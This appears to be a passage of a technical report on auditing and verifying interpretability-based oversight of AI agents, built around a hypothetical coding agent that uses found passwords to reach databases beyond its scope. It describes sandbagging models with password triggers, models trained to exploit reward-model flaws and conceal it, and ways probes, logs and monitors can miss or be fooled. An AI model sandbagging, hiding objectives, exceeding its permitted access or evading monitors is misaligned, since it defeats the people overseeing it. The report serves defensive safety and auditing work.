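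According to the post, another kind of failure is harder to detect. Ordinary training on tasks, with no penalty from any monitor, can change what the model treats as acceptable, so that a shortcut comes to look like a reasonable strategy and there is no deception for the probe to find. This account is second-hand, but the mechanism is plausible and would affect the billing rule. If the company rewarded its agent for every repaired test, including those it repaired with passwords it had found, the agent might stop representing such logins as out of scope. The probe would raise fewer alerts even though it was working correctly, and the company could mistake this for better behaviour. A check that compares each action with the written list would still detect the logins, as long as it had access to a record of which systems the agent's scripts contacted.

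## How an outside party can check the claims

Suppose a hospital uses the billing company's software, and its patients' records are in the customer database. The company assures the hospital that its coding agent pauses whenever it represents the next action as out of scope. This assurance rests on three claims: that the probe measures what the company says it measures, that it was running on the model that did the work, and that the agent paused when the probe raised an alert. Each can be false while the others are true. The probe may respond to passwords rather than scope. The company may have updated the agent but kept a probe tested only on the old version. Or the company's software may record an alert and let the tool call proceed anyway.

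The hospital needs different evidence for each claim. It can use experiments to check what a probe measures, and cryptography and logs to check what the company's computers did.

### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one team trains a hidden property into a model, and another team tries to find it without knowing what it is. The organisers know what the property is, so they can check whether the second team found it. Nobody can check an audit of an ordinary model this way, because nobody knows what there was to find.

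In 2025, Anthropic had four teams investigate a model with the secret aim of exploiting flaws in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic gave the model this aim. Anthropic first trained it on invented documents about 52 such flaws, including a preference for answers that recommend a film or give a country's population in brackets. Further training taught the model to exploit most of these flaws and to hide that it was doing so. Three of the four teams found the aim, according to *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025).

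People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic therefore gave the same model to AI agents, which can start afresh each time. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent found the aim in 13% of runs, and that pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search of the training data were key to finding it. But Anthropic had also used this game to develop the agents, so they might do worse on a new one.

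The game that AISI published in December 2025 was harder, because some of the models had nothing to hide. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested ways to detect sandbagging, which means that a model conceals how capable it is during a test. A red team prepared five models with the names of trees:

- Cedar imitated a much smaller model on many tests unless its input began with a secret password.
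- Oak underperformed only on hacking exercises, and only when the descriptions of its tools had the usual indentation.
- Baobab and Maple were harmless but had odd habits. Baobab overused double negatives, as Oak did, and Maple sometimes switched languages.
- Yew was a harmless small model with extra layers that did nothing, so that it looked like a larger one.

A blue team had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbaggers without training the models, then another 80 in which it could train them. To win, it had to assign a probability of sandbagging of at least 90% to each sandbagger and no more than 50% to each harmless model, with evidence a referee could follow.

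The blue team classified only one of the five models correctly in the first phase. It caught Oak but wrongly flagged all three harmless models, and wrote that it was "confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". In the second phase it caught Cedar and cleared Maple but lost confidence about Oak, so it ended with two out of five correct, slightly worse than tossing a coin. The scoring rules may have led the team to overstate its confidence, but it also ranked the models poorly, giving Cedar the lowest probability of all in the first phase.

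The table shows how well ten methods detected sandbagging. The researchers tried the methods marked with an asterisk only after the game, when they already knew the answers.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Reading records of the tests | Found nothing suspicious in Cedar and a good deal in harmless models |
| Changing the prompt to improve performance | Improved some harmless models as much as the sandbaggers |
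| Having the model write the user's side of the conversation | Sandbaggers gave themselves away no more often than harmless models |
| Deception probes | Pointed to Cedar, but double negatives also set them off |
| Sandbagging probes* | About as useful as the deception probes |
| Adding noise to the model* | Ambiguous, with false alarms |
| Sparse autoencoders* | Some suspicious features, but perhaps not enough for a team that didn't know the answers |
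| Training on one correct answer from the same test | Exposed Cedar and would have exposed Oak, but also improved some harmless models |
| Training on a correct answer from another test | Helped against Cedar's broad sandbagging but not Oak's narrow kind |
| Training the model not to refuse | Did not improve the sandbaggers |

The deception probes are the most instructive case for rules on reasoning. Their scores were high for Cedar across many tests, more consistently than for any other model. The scores correctly indicated deception, but the blue team mostly disregarded them in the first phase because it had no good way to check that the probes were detecting deception and not something else.

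Five models are also far too few to measure an error rate. Even if a tool sorted 20 models without a mistake, its true accuracy could be as low as 86%, at 95% confidence.

### How far planted properties stand in for natural ones

A tool's success in these games depends heavily on how the organisers planted the property. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used four methods to train 14 behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, into copies of Llama 3.3 70B. An AI investigator questioned each of the 56 resulting models and submitted ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right. The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat and 58.0% with the best additional tool, which has another model write many texts for the target to continue.

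White-box tools helped with some models but not others. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker of two kinds of concealment training. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from example conversations. On models with the stronger concealment training, tools that had helped with easier models often made the investigator less successful.

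In Anthropic's game, two prompting tricks revealed information about the model's aim in 1.2% and 11.4% of attempts, but they revealed almost nothing in the replication, where the model had the same aim.

One reason why white-box tools can look better than they are is that narrow training leaves an artificial trace. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared 33 specially trained models with the versions from before that training. The researchers ran both versions on 10,000 ordinary texts and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens:

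$$\bar{\boldsymbol{\delta}}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(\mathbf{h}^{\text{after}}_{n,j} - \mathbf{h}^{\text{before}}_{n,j}\right).$$

They then converted this average into words. For a model that had learned false facts about baking cakes, the top result was "Culinary", even though the texts had nothing to do with cooking. An AI investigator with this information was more than twice as good at identifying the general subject of the training as one that could only chat with the models. Mixing unrelated material into the training removed most of the trace, so a property that a model learns during broad training may be much harder to find.

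Planted properties can also be harder to find than natural ones. Taylor and colleagues directly trained their models to underperform, so the models didn't need to reason about doing it, and reading their chains of thought could not expose them. A model that decided for itself to underperform might write down its plan. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether tools that help detect planted behaviours also help with natural ones.

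A game should also include unaltered models, to count false alarms. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), an AI auditor read 200 answers from an ordinary Llama model with no hidden behaviour added. The auditor correctly reported no hidden behaviour only about half the time, though its false alarms were mostly vague, harmless-sounding goals.

An auditor could adapt the idea to the billing company's probe by training some copies of the coding agent to knowingly exceed their scope, training others to have harmless habits, such as frequent talk of passwords, and leaving the rest unaltered. If the probe flagged the copies with harmless habits, the auditor would have found that it relies on a shortcut. If it missed the copies trained to exceed their scope, the result would be harder to interpret, because the extra training might have changed how the model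 represents scope. The auditor should therefore also test the probe on the unaltered agent, using the auditor's own labelled cases, and run the causal tests described earlier.

This work is still necessary because the hospital wants to know how often a particular probe is wrong, and only the probe's own readings can show that. The chat-based tools that succeeded in *AuditBench* help an auditor look for an unknown problem.

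### Proving that the tool ran

Even a thoroughly tested probe protects nobody if the company leaves it off. To show that it was on, the company could start by publishing a hash, a short fingerprint of everything that matters to the reading:

$$c = \text{hash}(\text{model weights},\ \mathbf{w},\ b,\ \text{threshold},\ \text{monitoring code}).$$

In practice, any change to these items changes *c*, but nobody can recover the weights from *c*. The remaining problem is to connect this fingerprint to a running computer.

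Attested inference does this with a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor that even the computer's owner cannot easily inspect or alter. When the server starts, this hardware computes the fingerprint of what the server has loaded. It then uses a key that the manufacturer built in to sign both the fingerprint and a random number from the hospital, so that the company can't reuse an old statement. The hospital checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the published one. It has to trust the manufacturer. It also has to know that this server ran its jobs, because a dishonest company could attest one server and send the jobs to another.

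A per-output certificate would tie each output to its input, the model's weights and the secure hardware that ran it. It would cover the probe only if the certificate's designers included the monitoring code in what the hardware measures.

A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics rather than trust in hardware. Software rewrites a computation as a long list of small equations, and the company proves that its secret numbers satisfy all of them without revealing the numbers. For the probe, the proof would show, among other things, that **w** · **h** + *b* exceeds the threshold. Ansari judges the extra time and computation for the largest models to be orders of magnitude too high for commercial use.

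Proving only the probe's calculation should take far less computation than proving the model's as well, because a probe needs only a tiny fraction of the computation the model does. That proof would not show that **h** came from the deployed model, but secure hardware could. Ansari cites researchers who have already explored proving selected parts of a computation and combining proofs with secure hardware.

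Signed reasoning blocks are the only one of these mechanisms in ordinary commercial use. Anthropic and Google attach a signature to a block of the model's reasoning, and when a customer sends the block back in a later request, the provider can check that nobody has changed it. Google's Gemini 3 Pro rejects some requests if the signature is missing. Because the provider does the checking, the signature protects the provider against altered reasoning more than it protects a customer, such as a hospital, against the provider.

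The table combines these limits with the ratings that Ansari gave on a four-point readiness scale, using providers' documentation from May 2026.

| Mechanism | What it proves | What it leaves open | Main cost | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attested inference | A server loaded the published model, probe and code | Whether that server did the work in question | Adapting secure hardware to serve models | The hardware is on sale, but the four large providers surveyed don't offer it through their model interfaces; two to three years away |
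| Per-output certificate | This output came from this input, these weights and this secure hardware | Whether a probe ran, unless the certificate covers it | Secure hardware, plus a certificate for every output | Research only; five to ten years away |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A stated computation with fixed secret weights gave this output | Whether the company proved the computation that matters | Very large amounts of computation | Works for small models; five to ten years away |
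| Signed reasoning block | The provider's model produced this text and nobody has altered it | Whether the text matches the computation behind the answer | Presumably small | In use at Anthropic and Google |

The ratings measure only whether the technology exists. They don't measure whether it would stop someone determined to cheat, and Ansari found no mechanism adequate against a company with the resources of a state.

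None of these mechanisms can show that a reading means what the company says it means. If the billing company's probe had learned to detect passwords, secure hardware would still confirm that the published probe ran, and a zero-knowledge proof would still confirm that its score was 0.82. Both would work just as well for a probe with random weights. A signature on the reasons the steered Qwen model invented for changing the volume would also have been valid.

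The experiments and the cryptography must therefore refer to the same model and probe. A test report should include the fingerprint of the model and probe the auditor examined, so the hospital can compare it with the fingerprint from the running server. After an update, the fingerprints would differ, and the hospital would know the old error rates may no longer apply.

### Showing that the response happened

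The pause takes place in the software that holds each tool call, which may run outside the secure hardware. That software could record every call, the probe's score, the decision and the time. To make later changes visible, it could compute a fingerprint for each entry that includes the previous one:

$$c_k = \text{hash}(\text{entry}_k,\ c_{k-1}).$$

If someone deletes or edits entry 57, every fingerprint from there on changes. The company could quietly recompute them all, so the hospital should receive the latest fingerprint regularly, perhaps every hour. The fingerprint the hospital holds will then no longer match the one recomputed from the altered log.

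Researchers have designed tamper-evident logs for agents, but commercial services have weaker protections. Ansari notes that Amazon's service keeps audit logs but doesn't sign individual calls, and that OpenAI checks the format of tool calls but doesn't sign them. Google signs tool calls, but only Google can check the signatures.

Even if every entry in the agent's log is correct, the log can't show a call that was never recorded. The auditor needs a second record that the agent's software doesn't control, such as the database's own list of logins. If the database shows a login at 14:02 and the agent's log shows a pause from 14:00 to 14:10, then either the pause failed or something else logged in. The auditor could also give the agent a task that leads to a decoy database and see whether it stops. This tests all the steps together, although an agent that recognises the decoy may behave better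 than usual.

### What an auditor needs to see

The blue team in the sandbagging game had the models' weights and complete records of their tests, including every hidden instruction. Few companies would give an outsider that much access. The access an auditor needs depends on the question, and each kind raises a different objection.

| Access | What the auditor can do with it | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
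| Model weights | Run causal tests, train altered copies, compare versions | Theft of the company's most valuable asset |
| Activations | Recalculate the probe's scores and train a rival probe | May reveal how the model works, or what users wrote |
| Labelled data | Check the labels against the rule and look for shortcuts | Trade secrets and customers' material |
| Probe and threshold | Measure recall and false alarms at the setting in use | Could help an attacker stay just below the threshold |
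| Logs | Check that the probe ran and the response followed | Users' privacy |

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes the same conflict for auditors who report to a company's own board. Access to logs, code and monitoring systems allows better assurance than policies and interviews do, but it increases the security risk. Using in-house auditors reduces that risk but raises doubts about their independence. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues) argues that public accountability requires external auditors as well, because decisions about these systems affect people outside the company.

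Gomez and colleagues list tiered access, clean rooms, and limits on the time and rate of access as compromises. Under tiered access, most of the audit team might see only error rates and system descriptions, while one or two vetted specialists work with the weights. In a clean room, auditors use the company's machines and take away only approved results. Because the company controls those machines, it could load a better-behaved model for the audit, so the auditor should check the model's fingerprint there too.

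Privacy is harder to settle because the most useful logs contain what people wrote, and sometimes the logs no longer exist. According to Ansari, OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and approved customers can opt out of having their content stored. A company could keep only the probe's score, the decision and a fingerprint of the text. An auditor could then confirm that the agent paused after every alert, but couldn't tell whether the alerts were right. To check that, someone has to read at least a sample of the sessions, with the customers' permission or with personal details removed.

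The auditor also has to keep its test cases secret. If the company sees them in advance, it can train the probe on them, and the test will reveal little about how the probe performs on new cases. Secure hardware could hold the auditor's cases and the company's weights together and release only the error rates. For small models, zero-knowledge proofs can prove a test result without revealing the weights. The evaluation services that Ansari examined at Amazon, Google and OpenAI don't sign their results, so an outsider has to take the reported score on trust.

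The billing company could answer the hospital's main question by letting an auditor test the deployed agent and its probe in a clean room. The auditor would bring several hundred labelled cases, run them through the agent and probe, and leave with the recall and false-positive rate for each kind of case. This test doesn't require a copy of the weights or the company's training data, but the auditor would need both to find out why any rates were poor.

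## Readiness criteria and maturity scales

Suppose the auditor finds that the billing company's probe catches 90% of out-of-scope steps and wrongly flags 1% of permitted ones. The hospital still has to decide whether that is good enough. Engineers often make such decisions with a readiness scale, which sets out the evidence a technology needs at each stage from first idea to routine use.

### From NASA's nine levels to machine learning

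NASA's technology readiness levels run from 1, when researchers have observed the basic principles, to 9, when the complete system has worked successfully in operation. *RAIL* (Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez, 2026) combines three later frameworks for AI into a single nine-level scale. A technology's level depends mainly on where the evidence comes from. Levels 1 to 4 rely on laboratory work, levels 5 and 6 on realistic conditions, and levels 7 to 9 on actual operation. The last column of the table applies the levels to the billing company's probe.

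| Level | Evidence | The billing company's probe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic principles, no experiments | Someone argues that activations should show when an agent regards an action as out of scope |
| 2 | A concrete use and first experiments on toy data | The probe separates a few dozen invented cases |
| 3 | Results against baselines on public or simulated tests | The probe beats a text filter in a simulation |
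| 4 | All components work together in a controlled setting | The probe, the threshold and the pause work on a test server |
| 5 | Good results on real, representative data | The probe does well on recorded sessions of the agent |
| 6 | A demonstration within a larger workflow, to people outside the research team | Billing staff watch the agent pause during a realistic repair |
| 7 | A working prototype in the real setting | The probe reads live sessions but doesn't pause them |
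| 8 | A complete system that meets all its requirements | The probe pauses live agents, after passing every test the company set |
| 9 | Sustained operation, with checks for decline and a process for retraining | The probe has worked for months, and the company retests it after each update |

Anthropic's trial of its weapons probe would count as level 7, because the probe scored live traffic in a shadow deployment. A probe that runs for years without any checks for decline stays at level 8.

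Technologies can also move down. One of the three frameworks, by Lavin and colleagues, includes "switchbacks" that return a project to an earlier stage. The billing company's probe would need one after every update to the agent, which would put its evidence back at level 4 until the company had repeated the tests on recorded sessions of the new version.

### Why a single level misleads

NASA designed its scale mainly for hardware, which tends to fail in predictable ways. Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, point out that an AI system can reach level 7 and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. They wrote about military systems and proposed five further criteria, each with a minimum standard that the system must meet:

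- alignment, meaning that the system pursues the goals its commanders intend;
- justified confidence, meaning that test results warrant the trust people place in it;
- governance, such as audits, version control and a way to switch the system off;
- data readiness;
- human readiness, such as training for the operators.

Vasquez and colleagues describe a related study in which some commercial systems at level 9 on NASA's technology readiness scale scored only 1 on a scale with criteria like these.

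The *RAIL* scale handles such gaps by capping the level. If *L* is the level that the test environment supports, and *c*<sub>1</sub> to *c*<sub>6</sub> are caps for six aspects of the work, such as the definition of the task and the quality of the data, then

$$\text{level} = \min(L, c_1, \ldots, c_6).$$

Suppose the billing company's probe already reads live sessions, which supports level 7, but nobody has settled what "out of scope" means. If a tool without that definition can be rated no higher than level 2, the probe is at level 2.

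The caps apply only when a description reveals a gap, because Vasquez and colleagues treat missing information as neutral. That is reasonable for sorting graduate theses, which they used to test their software. For a safeguard, it would reward a company for not publishing its tool's false-positive rate, so a regulator should count missing evidence against the tool.

A tool's readiness level also depends on how broad a task its developers claim it can do. Vasquez and colleagues report that work for the European Commission found that only narrow AI applications reach the highest levels, so they rate each technology at the breadth its developers claim. A probe for requests about chemical weapons might deserve level 8 if its developers describe it that way, but level 3 if they call it a "probe for harmful intent".

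For an interpretability tool, a level means little unless it names the concept, the model and the response. AISI's tests of deception probes showed how much the concept and the model matter, since a probe that did well on prompted lies was close to guessing on trained ones. The effect of the response is easy to calculate. If an organisation can handle *B* false alarms a day and its agents take *N* permitted steps a day, the highest tolerable false-positive rate is

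$$f_{\max} = \frac{B}{N}.$$

The billing company's agents take about a million permitted steps a day. If a reviewing model can check 10,000 false alarms a day, the probe's false-positive rate can be as high as 1%. If every alarm halts an agent and staff can deal with 100 unnecessary halts a day, the limit is 0.01%. The auditor's probe, at 1%, is therefore good enough to alert a reviewing model, but its false-positive rate is a hundred times too high for it to halt agents by itself.

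A stricter limit also takes more testing. Ruling out a false-alarm rate above 0.01% at 95% confidence takes about 30,000 permitted steps without a false alarm, a hundred times as many as for 1%.

### Ansari's twenty mechanisms

Ansari's taxonomy, published in September 2026, is the broadest attempt so far to rate tools for governing models in use. It has four levels, and the numbers run in the opposite direction from NASA's:

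1. currently deployable: a major provider already uses the underlying technology commercially;
2. near-term: the technology exists but needs two or three years of integration or scaling up;
3. requires R&D: important parts are missing, and the work may take five to ten years;
4. speculative: the mechanism exists only as an academic idea.

Ansari rated six mechanisms for monitoring, seven for verification and seven for enforcement, and found fifteen of the twenty currently deployable.

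| Rating | Monitoring | Verification | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable (15) | Token counts for each request; separate counts for reasoning and reused text; records of the region that served a request; account identity and request logs | Signed tool calls; reports of capability tests; logs of retrieved sources; chain-of-thought monitorability | Licences and access control; output filters; limits on where a model runs; rate limits; permissions for agents' actions; isolated environments for tools; an off-switch |
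| Near-term (2) | Classifying work by the parts of the model it activates | Attested inference | – |
| Requires R&D (2) | – | Zero-knowledge proofs; per-output certificates | – |
| Speculative (1) | Power and cost of each request | – | – |

Most of these mechanisms are unrelated to a model's reasoning. Apart from chain-of-thought monitorability, the most closely related is the near-term method of classifying work. Some models send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks, called experts, and a log of the active experts could show whether the model was writing code or recalling facts. Providers' systems already generate this information, but none of the providers Ansari surveyed shares it. Such a log would be far too coarse to show whether an agent thinks it is exceeding its scope.

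"Deployable" also means only that the technology is on the market. Ansari assesses separately whether people could get around it, considering twelve kinds of adversary that combine three levels of resources with four roles (developer, deployer, user and someone who retrains the model). Thirteen of the twenty mechanisms are adequate against a user with few resources, but only three are adequate against a user with the resources of a state. Chain-of-thought monitorability is adequate against two of the twelve kinds of adversary, partly adequate against five and inadequate against five.

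Other experts might rate the mechanisms differently. A second person independently rated a random seven of the twenty and agreed with Ansari on five. Some of that agreement could be luck, so Ansari reports Cohen's kappa, which corrects for it. If *p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed share of matches and *p*<sub>e</sub> the share expected by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{5/7 - 19/49}{1 - 19/49} \approx 0.53.$$

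The chance figure of 19/49 assumes that Ansari rated five of the seven mechanisms deployable, one near-term and one in need of R&D, which is the only split that fits the published results. The paper's headline figure is a kappa of 0.74, which weights each disagreement by the square of its size. This is higher than the unweighted kappa because the ratings were only one step apart in both disagreements.

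Seven mechanisms are too few to tell how reliable the ratings are. The raters agreed on five, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 29% to 96% for the true agreement rate. They disagreed on signed tool calls and chain-of-thought monitorability, and the second rater was more cautious about both.

### Exposed reasoning and faithful reasoning

Ansari defines chain-of-thought monitorability as an outsider's ability to confirm that a model reasons in a permitted way, detect misalignment or deception, and trace the causes that lead from the prompt to the output. The rating of "currently deployable", however, is based only on the fact that three providers show customers some form of the model's reasoning. Ansari acknowledges that detecting deception and tracing causes depend on the reasoning text being faithful, which current evidence does not establish. Ansari treats faithfulness as a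 question of how well the mechanism works, and the rating covers only whether it is available.

Developers differ in how much of a model's reasoning they reveal. Ansari reports that OpenAI gives customers only summaries. Google displays the full reasoning in a console, but software that calls the model receives only a signature. Ansari reports that Anthropic offers the raw text, but Duzan and Cooper Stickland received only summaries from the three Claude models they tested.

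Splitting the rating would have been clearer. Ansari does this for reports of capability tests, rating them deployable as plain reports but requiring R&D as results that outsiders can verify cryptographically. Chain-of-thought monitorability could likewise have one rating for showing the text and a lower one for showing text that matches the computation. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) argues for this kind of separation. It describes a chain from a model's internal computation to its written reasoning and then to the monitor, and notes that each link has its own limits.

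The rating may also become outdated even if providers keep exposing the same text. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) cites recent evidence that frontier systems' reasoning is becoming harder to understand from their chains of thought, and OpenAI's results for Astra are consistent with this.

Ansari rates reading activations much lower, as research-stage, because none of the surveyed providers offers it through its model interface. Yet Google has deployed probes on Gemini, and OpenAI's monitoring of its own models begins with them. Simple probes arguably meet Ansari's definition of "deployable", which requires commercial use at a major provider. The low rating makes more sense from the point of view of a customer such as a hospital, which can't buy access to the activations it would need to run its own probes.

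### How AISI expects oversight to change

Readiness ratings describe the present, whereas AISI's *Loss of Oversight* (May 2026) considers what could make current tools less useful. Taylor and colleagues interviewed 25 experts from leading AI developers, government, non-profits and universities, and reviewed the literature. They identified more than twenty ways in which the ability to audit, monitor and investigate AI systems could decline.

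They regard white-box methods as a promising fallback that is not yet mature enough to make up for losses elsewhere. Taylor's summary distinguishes simple techniques such as linear probes, which companies are starting to use in some products, from more advanced ones, which auditors use experimentally but which aren't ready for broad use where safety depends on them. This is more useful than a single rating because it separates the tools and their uses.

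The AISI team rated each possible cause of decline by likelihood and severity. "Likely" means a 55% to 75% chance that the problem will reach the stated severity before AI systems fully automate AI research. Severity describes the damage to one source of evidence, such as the chain of thought. At the highest level, the source would be substantially compromised with no clear replacement. The two ratings therefore describe the risk of losing a source of evidence, and don't directly measure how likely a catastrophe is.

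It can be fairly safe to predict that at least one of several problems will occur, even when each one is uncertain. If two independent problems each have a 65% chance, the chance that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.35<sup>2</sup>, or about 88%. If two problems with the same individual chances share a cause, it is less likely that at least one occurs but more likely that both do. For example, a new architecture could shorten the written reasoning and also change the activations that existing probes read. Taylor recommends research into which monitoring methods are likely to fail for the same reasons.

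These likelihoods are the judgements of AISI's researchers. The experts they interviewed disagreed on several points that affect how ready interpretability tools need to be. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* describes four of these disagreements, and Taylor adds the question about non-human concepts.

| Disagreement | Why it matters for rules on reasoning |
|---|---|
| Will designs that reason in hidden internal states replace those that reason in text? | If they do, monitors will depend much more on activations |
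| Can watching and blocking actions prevent enough harm? | If so, many rules won't need to mention reasoning |
| Do tests that tempt a model to misbehave reveal how it would normally act? | If not, probes tested on such cases may have misleading error rates |
| Will training a model to be honest and open about its reasoning carry over to real use? | If not, a model's reports about itself can't replace outside tools |
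| How far will models use concepts that people don't share, and how much will it matter? | A probe for a human concept may have nothing to find |

Current oversight looks better than this list might suggest. Taylor, writing only for himself, calls it "Not great, not terrible". He thinks monitors can usually catch models that deliberately misbehave, and auditors can usually find a hidden goal if the model is aware of having it. Problems the model is unaware of are usually much harder to detect. This distinction matters for the billing company, whose rule covers only actions the agent itself represents as out of scope.

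UK AISI warns that some losses could go unnoticed because developers don't routinely track the properties that oversight depends on. Taylor therefore recommends that developers state which properties their safety claims rely on and forecast whether those properties will last. For the billing company, one such property is that the agent's activations still separate permitted from forbidden actions after further training.

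### Whether a reading changes a decision

An accurate tool can still be of no use. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) propose judging interpretability research by whether it leads people to make decisions outside interpretability that they would not otherwise have made. They rate a result by how concrete the proposed action is and how well it has been tested. "This could inform safety research" scores low on both. "Pause the agent when the score exceeds 0.7" is concrete, but it remains a hypothesis until someone measures the effect of the pauses.

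Their checklist tells researchers to define the problem, identify who will use the result, propose an action, test it, and do so on large models and realistic data. It ends with criteria for success. The method should:

- do better than standard alternatives such as prompting and fine-tuning;
- work across different settings and repeated training runs;
- have the intended effect without damaging other abilities;
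- give explanations that its users find helpful.

Much of the field falls short of this standard. Orgad and colleagues report that even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of the papers submitted had at least one reviewer who considered them insufficiently actionable. They also note that many studies examine only the prediction of a single token, whereas coding agents work in long sessions. The paper is a position statement about how to judge research, so it doesn't say how good a method must be before a company or a regulator should rely on it.

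To compare the probe with alternatives, the billing company would count the out-of-scope steps that the probe catches and a monitor reading the text would miss. The LessWrong post *Rogue AI Agents* raises the possibility that probes for risky tool calls partly recover evidence that is already in the text. It says that whether such probes catch failures that current monitors miss is an open question. *Telling FIBS* gives some reason for optimism, since its best probe caught more sabotage than a language model that read the agents' actions, but that model didn't see the agents' reasoning.

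### Detecting an error in time to correct it

Ruddell (2026), in *Silent Commitment Failure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models*, proposes a measure called governability. A model is governable on a task if its errors are detectable before it commits to an answer and correctable once someone has detected them. The two conditions give four categories:

| | Correction works | Correction doesn't work |
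|---|---|---|
| Warning before the error | Governable: detect and correct automatically | Monitor only: block the action or ask a person |
| No warning | Steer blind: nobody knows when to correct | Ungovernable: use another model or an outside check |

This helps a company choose a response. A good probe without a reliable steering vector belongs under "monitor only". If the company has a good vector but no reliable probe, the case belongs under "steer blind", and the company would have to steer all the time or not at all.

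The experimental results are much less certain. Ruddell, the sole author of the preprint, looked for a warning signal in the activations of three instruction-following models with roughly 3 to 7 billion parameters. Two showed no signal before a wrong answer. When the software always picked the most probable next token, Phi-3-mini showed one every time, about 57 tokens in advance. When the software sampled tokens at random according to their probabilities, as chat products often do, the detector found the signal in only 34% of cases.

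If this holds up, a tool's error rate depends on the software settings as well as the model, and a company must test its probe with the settings it uses in practice. But a test of three small models can't show how common the problem is. "No signal" means only that this detector found none, and another probe might have found one. The detector's formulas are available only on request, so other researchers can't repeat the experiment from the paper alone.

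Ruddell further claims that a model's original training determines whether the signal exists and that light fine-tuning can't add it. The supporting experiment compared Phi-3 with Mistral, which differ in much more than architecture, so it can't show which difference was responsible. The measure also concerns wrong answers, so it wouldn't cover an agent that correctly works out how to log in to a forbidden database.

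### Criteria for the four responses

The table below is this report's own synthesis. It lists the evidence a company should have before basing each response on a reading of a model's reasoning.

| Criterion | Record | Alert | Halt | Steer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defined concept | A working definition | Two people usually label the same case the same way | The same, with borderline cases settled in advance | As for a halt, plus a definition of the wanted behaviour |
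| Error rate on real traffic | A sample that people check later | Few missed cases, and no more false alarms than reviewers can handle | Recall and false alarms at a fixed threshold, before the action, for each kind of case | As for a halt |
| Causal evidence | Not needed | Not needed | Helpful | Needed |
| Success and side effects of steering | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | Needed, case by case and in comparison with a prompt |
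| Independent replication | Needed if outsiders rely on the log | Needed if outsiders rely on the alerts | Needed if the halt protects others | Needed, for both the reading and the change |
| Retest after updates | Before anyone compares logs from different versions | Before reviewers rely on alerts from the new version | Before the new version starts work | Before the new version starts work, including layer and strength |

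The requirements become stricter from left to right because people have fewer chances to correct a mistake. Steering requires causal evidence, whereas such evidence is helpful but not essential for a halt because software outside the model does the stopping.

Independent replication should have its own row because others may not be able to reproduce a good error rate, as AISI found when it repeated Apollo Research's work on deception probes. Cryptographic proof that the probe ran would not have revealed this problem.

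The table gives no universal pass marks. The acceptable false-positive rate depends on the number of permitted steps and on who handles the alarms, and the acceptable number of misses depends on how much damage one breach can do. A company should therefore write down its own limits before it sees the test results.

### How probes, circuit tracing and steering measure up

Published research meets these criteria very unevenly. The ratings below are also this reference's own, and they apply to each type of tool in general, so a particular probe or vector could do better or worse.

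| Criterion | Probes | Circuit tracing | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defined concept | Partly met: clear for requests about weapons or cyberattacks, but researchers still argue about what counts as a lie | Not met: researchers usually name features after finding them, and rewording a sentence can change which ones appear | Partly met: refusal and backtracking are easy to recognise, but "better reasoning" is not |
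| Error rate on real traffic | Partly met: Anthropic measured how often its system flagged live traffic, but not how many flags were wrong or how many attacks it missed | Not met: the method for finding faulty steps was tested only on logic and maths problems, where it flagged 37% to 80% of correct steps | Not met: the main experiments used test questions, and a rule would add the errors of whatever triggers the steering |
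| Causal evidence | Partly met: steering confirmed the tool-call direction, but the direction for settled losses barely affected the model's bets | Partly met: two selected repairs to a model's reasoning worked | Partly met: steering often changes what a model does, but few experiments show that it changes the reasoning behind it |
| Success and side effects of steering | Not applicable: a probe only reads | Not met: two successful repairs don't give a success rate | Partly met: researchers have measured both, with many failures and more harmful side effects than beneficial ones |
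| Independent replication | Partly met: AISI repeated Apollo's work, but nobody outside the companies appears to have tested the probes in production | Not met: the results on faulty steps come from one team | Partly met: independent tests on up to 36 models found that many did not improve |
| Retest after updates | Partly met: retraining is cheap, but each version needs labelled cases, and the new probe may do worse | Not met: a new version may need new transcoders, and the analysis is expensive | Partly met: a retest is quick to run, but the right strength can differ greatly even between related models |

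Probes are ready to produce records, and they can send alerts where someone has defined the concept to be detected and measured the probe's errors. For events as rare as out-of-scope steps, a reviewer must also remove most of the false alarms before a probe's alert can trigger a halt.

Circuit tracing isn't ready to trigger any response while a model is working. It is useful in investigations, where a researcher has time to follow one decision through the model and check a suspected cause by intervening. After a breach, an investigator could use it to find a feature that contributed to the agent's choice, then build a probe for that feature that takes little compute to run.

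Steering comes closest to meeting the requirements when it is used to control refusals. In tests on small, older chat models with simple requests, conditional steering made the models refuse many more harmful prompts and only a few more harmless ones. Prompts and inserted text remain the better choice for changing an agent's reasoning until someone shows that steering works where those methods fail.

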